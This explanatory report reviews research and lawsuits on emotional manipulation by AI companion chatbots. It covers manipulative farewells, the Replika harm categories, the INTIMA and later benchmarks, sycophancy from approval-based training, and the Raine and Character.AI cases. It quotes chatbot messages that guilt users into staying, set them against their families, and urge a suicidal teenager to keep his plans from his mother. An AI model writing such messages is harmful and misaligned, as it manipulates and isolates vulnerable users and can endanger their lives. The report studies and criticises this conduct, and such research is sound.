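The neutral answer closed the conversation, while the manipulative lines asked a question, made a demand or left something unfinished. A harmless question such as "Any plans for tonight?" might also have kept people chatting for a while. The experiment didn't include a friendly open-ended reply for comparison, so it can't show how much of the effect came from emotional pressure and how much from people's habit of answering when someone speaks to them.

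People differed widely in how long they stayed. After Jessie grabbed the user's arm, the average stay was 63 seconds, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 125 seconds. Figures like these arise when many people leave almost at once and a few stay for several minutes. The paper doesn't describe the people who stayed longest, who would be the most interesting group for anyone worried about vulnerable users.

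### Curiosity, anger and good manners

After the chat, participants rated how much curiosity, anger, guilt and enjoyment they felt when Jessie answered their goodbye. The researchers used these ratings in a mediation analysis, which tests whether a message changed a feeling and whether people who felt it more strongly stayed longer or wrote more.

Curiosity helped explain why the "one more thing" line worked, on all three measures. Anger helped explain the extra messages and words after all five lines, but not the extra time, which fits people sending a quick retort. One participant answered the arm-grabbing line with "Are you threatening me?" Enjoyment did not help explain any of the effects, which counts against the defence that the lines weren't manipulative because people stayed for fun.

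Guilt did not explain the results either, even when the chatbot said "I exist solely for you". The researchers had doubted that it would, since people seldom feel guilty about leaving someone they met 15 minutes ago. This is weak evidence about how someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year would feel. People may also be reluctant to admit feeling guilty about a chatbot.

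Participants' replies make the absence of guilt less clear-cut. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued for at least one more message, 50 for each line. About 75% of the participants repeated that they were leaving, and 43% were polite about it. Only 15% reacted negatively. Someone whose arm Jessie had grabbed offered to come back "Maybe after 8:00 pm EST". Another person kept reassuring Jessie after it wrote that it feared being left alone again. These replies may reflect guilt or just the manners people use with anyone who seems upset, but either way they kept people in the conversation after they had decided to go.

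The experiment prescribed the first manipulative line, and Jessie's later plea apparently came from the model continuing in the same style. Similarly, a companion that has made one jealous remark becomes more likely to make another.

The analysis of feelings is weaker evidence than the times and message counts. Random assignment means that Jessie's lines caused the extra engagement, but participants' anger and curiosity were not randomly assigned, so the experiment can't establish that those feelings caused it. Participants also rated their feelings after the chat ended, so a pleasant or irritating exchange could have affected how they remembered the goodbye.

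*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, 2026), the abstract of a talk given in April, is a later summary of the research. It reports that curiosity does less to keep people in the chat when they perceive an intention to manipulate them. If that holds outside the laboratory, teaching users to recognise manipulation could make it less effective.

### Five minutes or fifteen

Persuasion often works better once two people know each other, so the researchers thought a longer chat might strengthen the effect. In June 2025, they tested this with 1,160 adults chosen to resemble the US population. (The abstract implies that all the experiments used such samples, but the paper doesn't describe the first experiment's 1,161 participants that way.) Participants talked to Jessie for either 5 or 15 minutes, then received the neutral goodbye or the curiosity hook.

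The hook worked again, and equally well after both lengths of conversation. Average curiosity was about 68 out of 100 with the hook and 51 without it, while enjoyment was about 57 either way. The lead researcher, quoted in the Harvard Gazette, concluded that no one should feel immune to this.

The warning is fair for curiosity hooks, which television writers have relied on for decades, but less certain for the other tactics. The experiment did not include neediness or guilt, which probably depend more on an existing bond. The difference between 5 and 15 minutes is also tiny compared with the difference between one evening and six months, so the result isn't evidence that attachment makes no difference.

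### Wanting to quit

After the first experiment, one participant posted a screenshot of Jessie's farewell on Reddit, where users called the chatbot clingy, whiny or possessive. One wrote that it reminded them of an ex-girlfriend who had threatened suicide if they left. These reactions prompted the researchers to ask whether manipulative goodbyes might drive customers away.

In one experiment, 1,137 adults saw a short exchange on an imaginary app called Companiona. A user said they were leaving, and the chatbot answered with one of five manipulative lines or with "Okay. That's all for now." Participants then rated their reactions from 0 to 100. The wish to stop using the app averaged 46 after the neutral answer, 74 after restraint, 70 after emotional neglect and 60 after pressure to respond. The intention to warn others followed the same pattern. Agreement that the company deserved to be sued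 rose from 17 after the neutral answer to 37 after restraint, still well below the midpoint of the scale.

Premature exit and the curiosity hook made people no more inclined to quit than the neutral answer did. The hook scored 43 on this measure, slightly below the neutral answer, although it had kept people in the chat longest in the earlier experiment. In *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026), a Tech Policy Press podcast, De Freitas attributes this to people being "not very good at detecting" such manipulation. But participants in the paper rated the hook as more manipulative than the neutral answer, which suggests that they noticed the manipulation but didn't mind it enough to leave.

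Hooks were only the fourth most common type of message in the audited apps, well behind emotional neglect, which works worst and annoys people far more. A company that knew these results and wanted to keep its customers would use hooks instead of pleading, so this is modest evidence against the idea that companies carefully designed the messages to maximise engagement. The pattern fits better with models that imitate needy lovers from fiction, or with crude training for engagement that didn't account for long-term resentment.

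The ratings come from people who read about an imaginary app, Companiona, and had no attachment to it, so they had nothing to lose by saying they would quit. A user with two years of history on a real app might be just as annoyed and stay anyway, and the people most hurt by a manipulative message may be the least able to leave.

Users who try to leave for good can face the same pressure. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026), an analysis of stories by people who felt addicted to chatbots, recorded emotional manipulation 11 times. One user who tried to give up an account saw the warning "You'll lose everything." Because the stories come from people who already had a problem, the count is evidence that such pressure occurs but can't establish how common it is.

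None of the farewell experiments followed anyone beyond a single session. They show that a sentence can keep a stranger chatting for about half a minute to a minute and a half longer. The researchers say future work should examine whether hundreds of such sentences make people lonelier, more dependent or less happy, and how they affect adolescents.

### Six years of Replika screenshots

*The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) examines real relationships with a companion chatbot, using posts from the largest Reddit forum for Replika users. The team, mostly at the National University of Singapore, downloaded posts from March 2017 to March 2023 and used software to extract the text from users' screenshots. This produced 35,390 conversation excerpts from 10,149 people.

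Two researchers read a random sample of 2,000 excerpts and drew up 13 categories of harmful behaviour. GPT-4o then labelled the rest. The study classified 29.3% of all the excerpts as harmful. The researchers had found harm in only 454 (22.7%) of those they read, so GPT-4o probably flagged excerpts more readily than they did.

Both figures come from screenshots that users chose to post, so they don't measure how often Replika conversations go wrong. People post screenshots when something is funny, touching or alarming, and some try to provoke alarming replies. In one popular challenge, users gave Replika an imaginary gun or knife to see what it would do. This may have inflated the largest category of harm, harassment and violence, which made up 34.3% of the harmful cases.

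Manipulation accounted for 365 excerpts, which is 3.5% of the harmful cases and about 1% of everything the team collected. The category covers covert influence, such as emotional blackmail, deception and gaslighting (making someone doubt their own perceptions), but also nudging users to buy things. In one example, Replika asked its user for a necklace that the user didn't have enough coins to buy.

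A separate category, control, covered open pressure and contained 639 excerpts. It included "I'll do anything to make you stay with me," so the kinds of messages found in the farewell audit could fall into either category. Together, the two categories make up 2.8% of all excerpts. The audit found manipulative replies after 31% of goodbyes on Replika. These figures are compatible because the 2.8% is a share of the screenshots that users chose to post, while the audit measured replies to goodbyes, when pressure to stay is most likely.

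Zhang and colleagues did not count jealousy separately. They mention that Replika expressed jealousy when users talked about human relationships, but only as an example of manipulation. They also had no category for turning users against friends or family. The closest example they published is in the "control" category, where Replika encouraged a user to leave work early to spend more time with it.

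The study did count infidelity, finding 314 excerpts in which the chatbot claimed or implied that it was involved with someone else. One user wrote, "My Replika cheated on me and she liked it". An app consistently optimised to bind users to their companion seems unlikely to produce this, though making users jealous can keep them talking.

Disregard was a far more common problem with Replika than manipulation. The team placed 1,358 excerpts in that category, almost four times as many as under manipulation. When one user wrote that their daughter was being bullied, Replika replied that it was Monday and time to get back to work. People who rely on a companion for comfort may be hurt more often by replies that miss the point than by clingy ones. But the forum posts end in March 2023, and the models have since become much better at following a conversation.

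### INTIMA and the tests of 2026

Neither the audit nor the Singapore study included general assistants such as ChatGPT. *INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025), a benchmark by researchers at Hugging Face, which hosts openly available AI models, partly fills this gap. It is a fixed set of 368 messages that a user might send to a chatbot they have grown fond of.

The team started with 53 detailed Reddit posts about companionship with ChatGPT and similar systems. They identified themes such as grief, naming the chatbot and preferring it to people, then had three language models write messages on each theme. One message reads in part, "I feel like you're the only one who truly understands me". They sent each message once to four general models: Google's Gemma-3, Microsoft's Phi-4, OpenAI's o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Another model, Qwen-3, then judged how strongly each reply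 showed eight traits. Four of these encourage companionship (flattery or agreement, human-like talk, keeping the user engaged, and isolation), and four set boundaries, for example by directing the user to other people.

All four models encouraged companionship more than they set boundaries, Gemma-3 the most and Phi-4 the least. This doesn't show that they manipulated users, because a model can score on the trait for keeping users engaged by asking ordinary follow-up questions, such as how a grieving user is coping.

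INTIMA has a score for isolation but none for jealousy. Isolation was the rarest of the companionship traits, and Qwen-3 usually rated the cases it detected as low or medium. To count as isolation, a reply has to present the AI as better than human company, so one that merely agreed with every complaint a user made about their friends would probably not qualify. Isolation appeared most often in replies to messages about intimacy or distress, where it could do the most damage.

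Kaffee and colleagues conclude that models set fewer boundaries when users are more vulnerable, but their results support this better for some models than for others. Claude was the most likely to resist being treated as a person when users wrote about love or friendship. It set few boundaries when they disclosed depression or loneliness, while o3-mini and Phi-4 set more. All the tests used a single message and a plain assistant with no romantic persona. All four models are also well behind current ones, so the study is more useful for its method than for its ranking of models.

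*INTIMA* has since become part of larger tests. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) applies *INTIMA*'s scores to simulated users who reveal personal matters over several turns, and it scores isolation and keeping users engaged separately. It also replaces the single judge with three language models that vote. All three gave different ratings in only about 1.6% of cases, which suggests the ratings are consistent, though models can all miss the same problems. *AICompanionBench* (2026) tests language models as judges by measuring how well they recognise harm in companion conversations. Its categories closely resemble those of the Singapore study, and both place emotional blackmail under manipulation.

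Some newer tests look more closely at what happens when a user wants to leave. *CompanionSafe* (2026) uses simulated users with detailed life stories, such as a divorced student in a remote area who has money problems and never confides in friends. Its categories include manipulation, and in one published example a judge model checks whether the chatbot respects a user's wish to leave. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite respected that wish and did not pressure the user to stay. This is only one conversation, but unlike the farewell audit, the test follows the exchange over several turns and takes the user's circumstances into account.

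*EUDAIMONIA* (2026) uses a much broader definition. A judge model looks for any "uncalled-for" attempt to prolong a conversation or bring the user back. This includes guilt-inducing lines such as "I thought you forgot about me", but also reassurances such as "I'm always here for you". A chatbot could therefore score high because it is manipulative or only because it is effusive. The test counts only behavior the user didn't ask for, so it is hard to apply to companion apps, where the user has asked for an affectionate friend.

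Whether a farewell counts as manipulative can depend on the definition, as an example recorded by Chen and Hiniker shows. When one young man left for school, his companion told him to enjoy his day and said it wanted to hear that night "how it all went". The Harvard team's six types would probably not cover this, since the message doesn't try to stop him from leaving. It could count as a hook under *EUDAIMONIA*'s rules, because it gives him a reason to return. A loving parent might say the same thing, and whether it is harmless depends on how many other people will ask him about his day.

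Projected jealousy still has no measured rate comparable to those for goodbyes. The audit, the Singapore taxonomy and INTIMA don't score it separately. The audit's design would work well for measuring it if the simulated user, after four friendly exchanges, mentioned dinner with a spouse instead of saying goodbye.

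## How constant agreement can turn a user away from family and friends

A chatbot can distance a user from her family by constantly agreeing with her, even if it never expresses jealousy. Suppose a woman complains about her sister every evening and the chatbot takes her side every time. After a few weeks she may stop phoning her sister, although the chatbot never told her to.

### Why chatbots agree so much

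Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests. A model can be sycophantic without saying anything false. If someone writes "I think I did something wrong" and the chatbot answers "You did what's right for you", it has contradicted their words and still told them what they hoped to hear. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, call this social sycophancy, in which a model affirms the user's actions, views and self-image. It is hard to catch because personal disputes, such as one over a cancelled dinner, have no reference answer to check the chatbot's reply against.

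Much of a chatbot's constant agreement comes from training on approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer trains the chatbot to score well with a reward model, which is itself trained on people's ratings of replies. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Technological folie à deux* that these raters have ordinary human biases. They prefer information that fits what they already believe, and they tend to reason towards comfortable conclusions. Their ratings therefore reward agreement as well as quality.

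Training can amplify a slight preference for agreement among raters. Suppose two replies to the woman's complaint are equally well written, and raters prefer the one that takes her side in 55 of 100 comparisons. The reward model learns to score agreement a little higher. A chatbot trained only to get the highest score would agree in all 100 cases. Developers usually limit how far this training can change a model, so the real effect is less extreme.

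Cheng and colleagues measured how often 11 models, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, endorsed what users said they had done. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The community had voted that all of these writers had, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. The models also endorsed 47% of the actions in a set of 6,560 statements about harmful behaviour, such as lying or forging a signature. On general requests for advice, they endorsed the writer's action about 48 percentage points more often than people, who did so 39% of the time.

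The paper's headline figure, that AI affirmed users "49% more often than humans", appears to be the average of these three results, which would make it a difference in percentage points, not a ratio. The rates also leave out replies that neither endorsed nor rejected the action, which were most of the replies to the advice requests and the harmful statements. Even so, siding with half of the people whom other readers had judged to be in the wrong is a lot of agreement.

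### The feedback loop

Dohnány and colleagues describe how such agreement could build up over many conversations. They call the process bidirectional belief amplification, because the user's beliefs and the chatbot's replies shape each other. Two of them treat patients in British mental health clinics, where they have seen similar patterns in people with emerging psychosis or mania.

In one example, a man tells a chatbot that his team didn't invite him to lunch and that it feels intentional. An agreeable chatbot might answer that being left out is hurtful and that such things are rarely accidents. The reply treats his suspicion as part of a pattern. Because it reads like the opinion of an outsider with no stake, he goes to work the next day more certain that his team meant to exclude him, and he looks for further signs. When two colleagues stop talking as he walks in, he reports this to the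 chatbot as proof.

By then the earlier conversation is part of the text the model continues, or the app has saved a note that his colleagues exclude him. The first confirmation makes the next more likely, just as one jealous remark makes another more likely. Meanwhile he has started eating alone, so he has fewer chances to hear from a colleague that they thought he was on leave that day. Psychiatrists call this kind of checking "reality testing", and most people do much of it by talking to others.

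A friend could also agree too readily, but she has other sources of information, while the chatbot normally has only the user's account. She may know his colleagues, remember that he had the same worry in his last job, or get tired of the subject.

Dohnány and colleagues expect the loop to affect some people more than others. People with psychosis tend to form confident beliefs on little evidence. Socially anxious people may prefer a companion that never rejects them. Isolated people have more time for long chats and fewer people to contradict what they read in them.

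To test the idea, the researchers ran 300 simulated conversations about the missed lunch, each ten turns long. One copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played a user with more or less paranoia, another played the chatbot in one of six styles, from paranoia-reinforcing to inquisitive, and a third rated the paranoia in each message from 1 to 10. More paranoia in the user's message predicted more in the chatbot's next one, with a coefficient of 0.45. The coefficient in the other direction was 0.37. (Zero would mean no influence.)

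Multiplying the two gives a rough estimate of the loop's strength. If the user's paranoia rises by one point, about 0.45 × 0.37, or 0.17 points, comes back to the user through the chatbot's reply, on top of any suspicion that would have persisted anyway. One exchange therefore adds little, and any danger would come from hundreds of them.

The simulation shows that the loop can occur between two copies of a language model, but the researchers acknowledge that it can't establish whether the loop occurs in people. They also instructed some of the chatbots to reinforce paranoia, so part of the effect was built in.

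### Sad users and warm chatbots

People voice their fears when they are upset, and companion apps answer warmly. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested how this combination affects a model's answers. They took real conversations between people and chatbots, had the chatbots' replies rewritten in a warmer style with the same content, and fine-tuned five models on the result. The fine-tuning took only 3,667 pairs of messages, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025).

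The researchers then asked the original and the warm models up to 500 questions from each of four standard tests, covering general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The warm models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often on average. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned being sad, and was 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief along with the question. In one example, a user writes that they feel down about everything lately and think the Earth is flat. The warm model says it is sorry to hear that and agrees that the Earth is flat. The paper's summary gives error rates 10 to 30 points higher, but the average for plain questions is below that range and the other two are near the bottom of it.

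Fine-tuning in general didn't cause the loss of accuracy. Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, blunt style, and their accuracy stayed about the same or improved. With one exception, the warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who ran only those tests would probably have missed the problem. Asking for warmth in a system prompt had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

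All five models date from 2024, and the experiment used questions with correct answers, which most questions about a marriage don't have. It is reasonable to expect that a model that won't correct a sad user about the shape of the Earth also won't challenge their view of their mother's motives, but the experiment didn't test that. Expressions of closeness to the chatbot did not widen the gap as sadness did. The risk may therefore depend more on how unhappy users are when they open the app than on how fond they are of the companion.

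### How agreement affects a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues also tested how agreement affects people, in three experiments with 2,405 US adults. In two of them, participants imagined being the person in the wrong in a quarrel taken from Reddit and read one reply. In the third, they recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The reply or chatbot either endorsed their actions or disapproved of them. The table shows how the ratings of people who got agreement differed from those of people who got disapproval, on a scale from 1 to 7.

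| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, friendly or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined quarrel, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller when people discussed their own lives, probably because they already had opinions about what had happened. When participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 75% of those who had met with disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had met with agreement.

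People whose chatbot agreed with them rated its replies as better and said they were about 13% more likely to come back for similar advice. Many described the agreeable chatbot as "objective" or "fair", and agreement had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective. Telling people that the reply came from an AI made them trust it less but did not protect them from this effect.

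A friendly tone did not significantly change how far people's judgement shifted. Together with the Oxford findings, this suggests that warmth causes harm mainly by changing what the model writes, and less by making readers more willing to believe it.

The experiments compared agreement with disapproval and had no neutral condition, because readers tended to take neutral replies as agreement. Some of the difference may therefore come from the critical replies making people humbler. The live chats included only the participant's side of the conflict, so some participants who felt less inclined to apologise may have had nothing to apologise for. The researchers measured intentions right after the chat, not whether participants acted on them.

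These studies support some steps in the loop better than others. Models agree too readily, especially when trained to be warm and when users are sad, and one agreeable conversation can change how a person sees a quarrel. None of the studies shows that people return more often because of this agreement, that a companion's replies grow more one-sided over weeks of stored conversation, or that users end up seeing less of their families. Dohnány and colleagues call many aspects of their proposal speculative.

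### From taking sides to keeping secrets

A chatbot's agreement turns into claims about a user's loved ones in small steps. A user writes that his father never listens. "That must be lonely" is sympathy. "He doesn't understand you" goes further, because it states as fact something about the father when the model's only information about him comes from his annoyed son. "I understand you" contrasts the father with the chatbot, and "you don't have to tell him" turns that contrast into permission to keep things from his father. Each reply fits the conversation before it, and a rater who saw only one of them might find it kind.

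The claim that only the chatbot knows the user is persuasive because it is partly true. People do tell chatbots things they hide from their relatives. But a father who has known his son for years can notice that he has stopped eating, while the chatbot has only what the son chose to type.

The clearest published examples come from the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died by suicide in April 2025. He had been using ChatGPT since September 2024, at first for homework. His parents found the chats after his death and sued OpenAI in August 2025. Their *First Amended Complaint* quotes many of the messages. The quotations apparently come from the saved chats, but the family's lawyers chose and shortened them, and the lawyers' claims about what caused the messages are allegations.

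In an early conversation about the meaning of life, Adam told ChatGPT that he lived for his family and wanted to see how their lives would unfold. Later he wrote that he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother. According to the complaint, ChatGPT replied that his brother might love him, but "he's only met the version of you you let him see", whereas it had seen everything and was "still your friend".

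In March 2025, Adam told ChatGPT that nobody else knew he had tried to end his life. It thanked him for his trust. Two days after that attempt he made another, and ChatGPT suggested how he could hide the injury. He wrote that he had then tried to get his mother to notice it, but that she had said nothing. ChatGPT described her as "the one person who should be paying attention" and added, "You're not invisible to me."

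A few days later he described a difficult talk with his mother about his mental health. ChatGPT called it "honestly wise" not to open up to her about this kind of pain for now. He then wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans in his room so that someone would find it and try to stop him. ChatGPT asked him not to, and wrote, "Let's make this space the first place where someone actually sees you." It offered to help him think about whom he might safely talk to in real life, or to "keep it just here, just us". The day before he died, he worried that his parents would blame themselves. ChatGPT said they would carry the weight for the rest of their lives, but that this did not mean he owed them survival.

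The complaint alleges that ChatGPT "actively worked to displace" Adam's family in pursuit of engagement. The messages don't show why the model wrote them, and much of their content fits simple agreement. Adam was hurt that his mother hadn't noticed, and the reply affirmed that hurt and added to it. But sycophancy alone doesn't explain the request to hide the sign. Adam had proposed something that might have brought help, and an agreeable reply would have supported his idea, but the chatbot argued against it. The model may have been continuing the story the two had built up, in which it was the only one who saw him.

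OpenAI told Fortune (2025) that it sympathized with the family and was reviewing the filing. The company also wrote in a blog post that it trains ChatGPT to direct people to crisis lines (Los Angeles Times, 2025). In November 2025 it denied responsibility in court. It argued that ChatGPT had pointed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, that he had been suicidal for years before using it, and that he had told it that people around him ignored his cries for help. The complaint itself mentions repeated suggestions to seek help. These accounts are compatible, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline in one message and advise silence at home in another, so counting only the referrals would miss the harmful advice.

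### The Texas complaint about screen limits

The other well-known example involves the companion app Character.AI. On 9 December 2024, two families sued its developer, the founders and Google in a federal court in Texas (*Complaint for Strict Liability, Negligence, Violations of Texas' Deceptive Trade Practices Act*, 2024). One was the family of J.F., an autistic 17-year-old whose parents limited his screen time. He was 15 when he had the conversations with the app, according to PhilSTAR Life.

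Michigan Public's *Lawsuit* (2024), an NPR report, describes how J.F. complained to a character about the limits on his phone use. In a screenshot that Fox News later showed, the character asks what he even does in the 12 hours when he can't use his phone. It then writes that it is sometimes not surprised to read news like "child kills parents after a decade of physical and emotional abuse", and that such things make it understand a little why this happens. It ends with "I just have no hope for your parents".

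Other characters allegedly sent him similar messages. One called Shonie told him it had hurt itself and that it had felt good for a moment. It also tried to talk him out of telling his parents about his own self-harm, and seemed to try to convince him that they didn't love him. According to the suit, as reported in IBTimes UK's *Parents File Lawsuit Against Character.AI*, a "psychologist" character suggested his parents had "stole[n] his childhood". His mother found the chats in the autumn of 2023, after taking his phone away.

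Tech Policy Press quotes the complaint as alleging that the app convinced J.F. that a limit of two hours of free time a day was "serious and depraved child abuse". The complaint also alleges that the app suggested killing his parents might be a reasonable response. The quoted message compares his parents to abusers whose children killed them and expresses sympathy for the children, but it doesn't tell him to kill his parents. J.F., a teenager, had complained about a common house rule, and by using the word "abuse", the reply put that rule in the same category as a decade of violence.

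Character.AI declined to comment on the pending case but said it had guardrails for teenagers, including a separate model meant to show them less sensitive content. Google said it was unrelated to Character.AI and had no role in designing or managing the app's model. Law360 reported that both companies agreed in January 2026 to settle a group of lawsuits over harm to underage users. The character's instructions and the rest of the conversation would help show whether the remark came from the model's agreeableness, a creator's script or a dark story that J.F. had started.

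### Telling isolation from good advice

Some users have relatives they should get away from. A woman whose husband hits her and takes her wages needs to hear that this is abuse, and she may have good reason to hide her plans from him. A chatbot that answered every complaint by urging family harmony would be dangerous to her. A safeguard that blocks all criticism of relatives would therefore harm users like her.

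Good advice of this kind is based on specific acts by the relative, such as violence, threats or control of money. It also directs the user to more people, such as a friend, a doctor or a domestic violence service, and recommends keeping the secret only from the person who is dangerous. The messages to Adam Raine did not meet these standards. His mother had missed a sign of his distress but had not threatened him, and the alternative to telling her was to tell nobody except the chatbot.

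A test could use pairs of messages with the same tone and distress but different facts. In one message, a boy's father limits his phone to two hours a day. In the other, the father locks him in his room and beats him. The tester counts how often the chatbot advises keeping away from the father in each case and subtracts one rate from the other. The figures below are invented.

| Chatbot | Advises distance in the abusive home | Advises distance in the ordinary quarrel | Difference |
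|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with every complaint | 95% | 85% | 10 points |
| Urges reconciliation every time | 15% | 5% | 10 points |
| Responds to the facts | 90% | 5% | 85 points |

A sycophantic chatbot would score best on a test that covered only abusive homes, and a test limited to ordinary quarrels would pass a chatbot that fails abuse victims. Comparing how a chatbot responds to the two situations reveals both problems.

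The tester should also record whom the reply suggests the user talk to. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies were less likely to consider the other person's point of view. Whether a reply does so would be a useful measure for ordinary quarrels but a misleading one in the abusive cases, where a reply that asks the victim to see the abuser's side is worse. The pairs should include users who play down violence, as victims often do. The tester should repeat each question after a long conversation full of complaints, since a chatbot that judges a single message well may not do so after fifty.

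Even a chatbot that passed would have only one side of the story, and a controlling husband can describe himself as the victim. A careful adviser asks what happened before deciding who is at fault.

### What clinicians mean by "AI psychosis"

A person with psychosis loses touch with reality, for example through delusions (fixed false beliefs), hallucinations or badly disorganised thinking. Since 2025, journalists and some doctors have used "AI psychosis" for cases in which such symptoms appear or get worse during heavy chatbot use. The term is not a recognised diagnosis, and several psychiatrists dislike it because most of the reported cases involve delusions without the other features of psychosis.

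The comparison with *folie à deux* is also in dispute. Classically, a person with psychosis passes a delusion on to someone close who isn't psychotic. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) objects that the comparison makes the chatbot the mad partner, although software can't be insane. It also points out that current diagnostic manuals no longer list *folie à deux* separately. Dohnány and colleagues say they use words like "belief" only as shorthand for the role a chatbot plays. They also offer a better image, a "single-person echo chamber", in which the user's own interpretations come back amplified and seem to come from someone else.

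Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco, reported treating 12 patients in 2025 whose psychosis-like symptoms were tied to long chatbot use. Most were young adults who were already vulnerable. Doctors at the same university described a woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) notes that many people in such reports had earlier mental health conditions, and that harmless use often gradually became harmful. In one recurring kind of case, people believe that a chatbot loves them.

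But psychosis alone can produce the same sequence. People who are becoming psychotic often withdraw from their families, sleep badly and pursue one idea for hours, which many now do while using a chatbot. Pierre, whom Eliza almost never contradicted, had begun to withdraw long before he installed the app. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* adds that, without systematic research, nobody knows what most of the people in the reported cases are suffering from.

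OpenAI's figures don't show whether ChatGPT affects users' mental health either. The company estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's users, or hundreds of thousands of people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. Schizophrenia alone affects about 0.3% of people, so many users of such a large service would show these signs even if it had no effect on their mental health.

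Saved chats could provide much stronger evidence for the loop than a diagnosis and a total of hours spent online, if they showed that a patient's certainty rose after the chatbot confirmed a belief and fell when it disagreed. Recovery after giving up the chatbot would be weaker evidence, because patients often start medication at the same time. Dohnány and colleagues suggest that clinicians ask whether a chatbot has confirmed beliefs that other people questioned, and whether the patient talks to friends and family less as a result.

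## Attachment, dependence and distress in user reports and trials

Unlike many of the patients in clinicians' reports, most people who use companion chatbots have not lost touch with reality and know they are typing to a program. Some still grieve when a company changes their chatbot, or feel bad about neglecting it. Researchers have studied these reactions in users' posts and, more recently, in trials that randomly assign people to different chatbots. The posts show how badly some users can be hurt. The trials have found small effects on the average user, but they have barely tested jealous or hostile messages.

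### Why the words can hurt someone who knows it is software

People can react to something as if it had feelings even when they know it doesn't. In a classic experiment by Heider and Simmel, which Freire and colleagues discuss, people watched simple shapes move and described pursuit, conflict, fear and escape. Freire and colleagues call the equivalent response to text "linguistic pareidolia", by analogy with seeing faces in clouds. A chatbot's user can feel rejected by something they don't believe is alive, just as a cinema audience can cry over a death without believing that the actor has died.

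De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, explains users' reactions through attachment theory, which psychologists first developed to describe the bond between infants and their carers. The theory holds that people under stress seek comfort from particular people and suffer when they lose them. A companion chatbot suits that role unusually well because it answers at any hour, seems sympathetic and rarely judges. In one interview study that De Freitas cites, 14 Replika users described chatting every day, and some kept the app open while they worked.

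Users also confide in companion chatbots, and after some months a chatbot's stored notes may mention an affair, a debt or a suicide attempt that the user has kept from everyone else. If the chatbot then writes something cruel, the remark seems to come from the only one who knows the whole story. The user can't easily ask a friend whether the remark was fair without revealing the secret.

A chatbot's apparent care adds to its influence. A user who has read "I worry about you" many times has some reason to take "your wife doesn't deserve you" as concern rather than an attack. Confiding in a chatbot can also be painful. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of people's chats with AI companions, one participant felt "really sad" about confiding in an AI because they had no one else to talk to.

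Users can also feel a sense of duty towards the chatbot. People seek comfort from those they are attached to, and they also want to give comfort when the other seems to be suffering. Psychologists treat this urge to give comfort as a separate caregiving system, and De Freitas argues that companions can "capture" it by displaying distress. A user who wants to leave must then give up a source of comfort and also abandon someone who appears to need them. Another participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* told a companion called Alaric that "it hurts to see you remain stuck".

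Jealousy would work on both systems at once. "You love her more than me" suggests that the companion's affection is at risk and that the companion needs consoling. This account is plausible, but nobody has tested it directly. De Freitas uses it to predict that a chatbot's pleas will keep people talking longer once they are attached to it, and that users who feel responsible for a chatbot will see less of other people, however much comfort they get from it. In the farewell experiments, guilt did not explain why people stayed, but those participants had talked to the chatbot for only 15 minutes.

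### Replika users before and after February 2023

The idea of a felt duty comes largely from Replika users themselves. In *Too Human and Not Human Enough* (2022), Laestadius and colleagues analysed 582 posts about mental health from a Reddit forum for the app. They used grounded theory, which meant building their categories from a close reading of the posts instead of testing an existing theory. According to *AI Companions for Young Adult Caregivers* (2026), Laestadius and colleagues described how emotional dependence on the chatbot had harmed some users' mental health.

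Laestadius and colleagues found that users felt Replika had needs and emotions they had to look after. This was closer to a difficult human relationship than to dependence on a phone or a video game, which usually means that a person can't stop wanting it. According to the summary of the study in *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), users experienced the chatbot as intimate, understanding and always present, and felt intense loss when the company abruptly changed it or ended the relationship.

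The researchers selected the 582 posts because they dealt with mental health, so the study can't show how common such harm is. But some users were already dependent on chatbots and felt obligated to them before ChatGPT, when the models were much weaker than today's.

In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority barred Replika from using Italians' personal data, citing risks to minors and emotionally vulnerable people. Within days, the company removed erotic role-play for users everywhere, and companions that had welcomed users' advances suddenly deflected them. Many users had paid for a romantic partner, and on Reddit they described the change as a rejection or a bereavement. The company later restored the feature for people who had joined before February 2023.

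*Mourning the Loss of AI Companions* (2026), by De Freitas and three colleagues, uses the change as a natural experiment, an event outside the researchers' control that affects many people at once. It compares Reddit posts from before and after the removal, and from before and after OpenAI replaced GPT-4 with GPT-5 in August 2025. According to De Freitas's summary of the results, both changes led to complaints. Replika users expressed more sadness, used more language that suggested poor mental health and more often wrote that their companion's personality was gone. In both groups, the distress was concentrated among people who had described the chatbot as a partner or similar figure.

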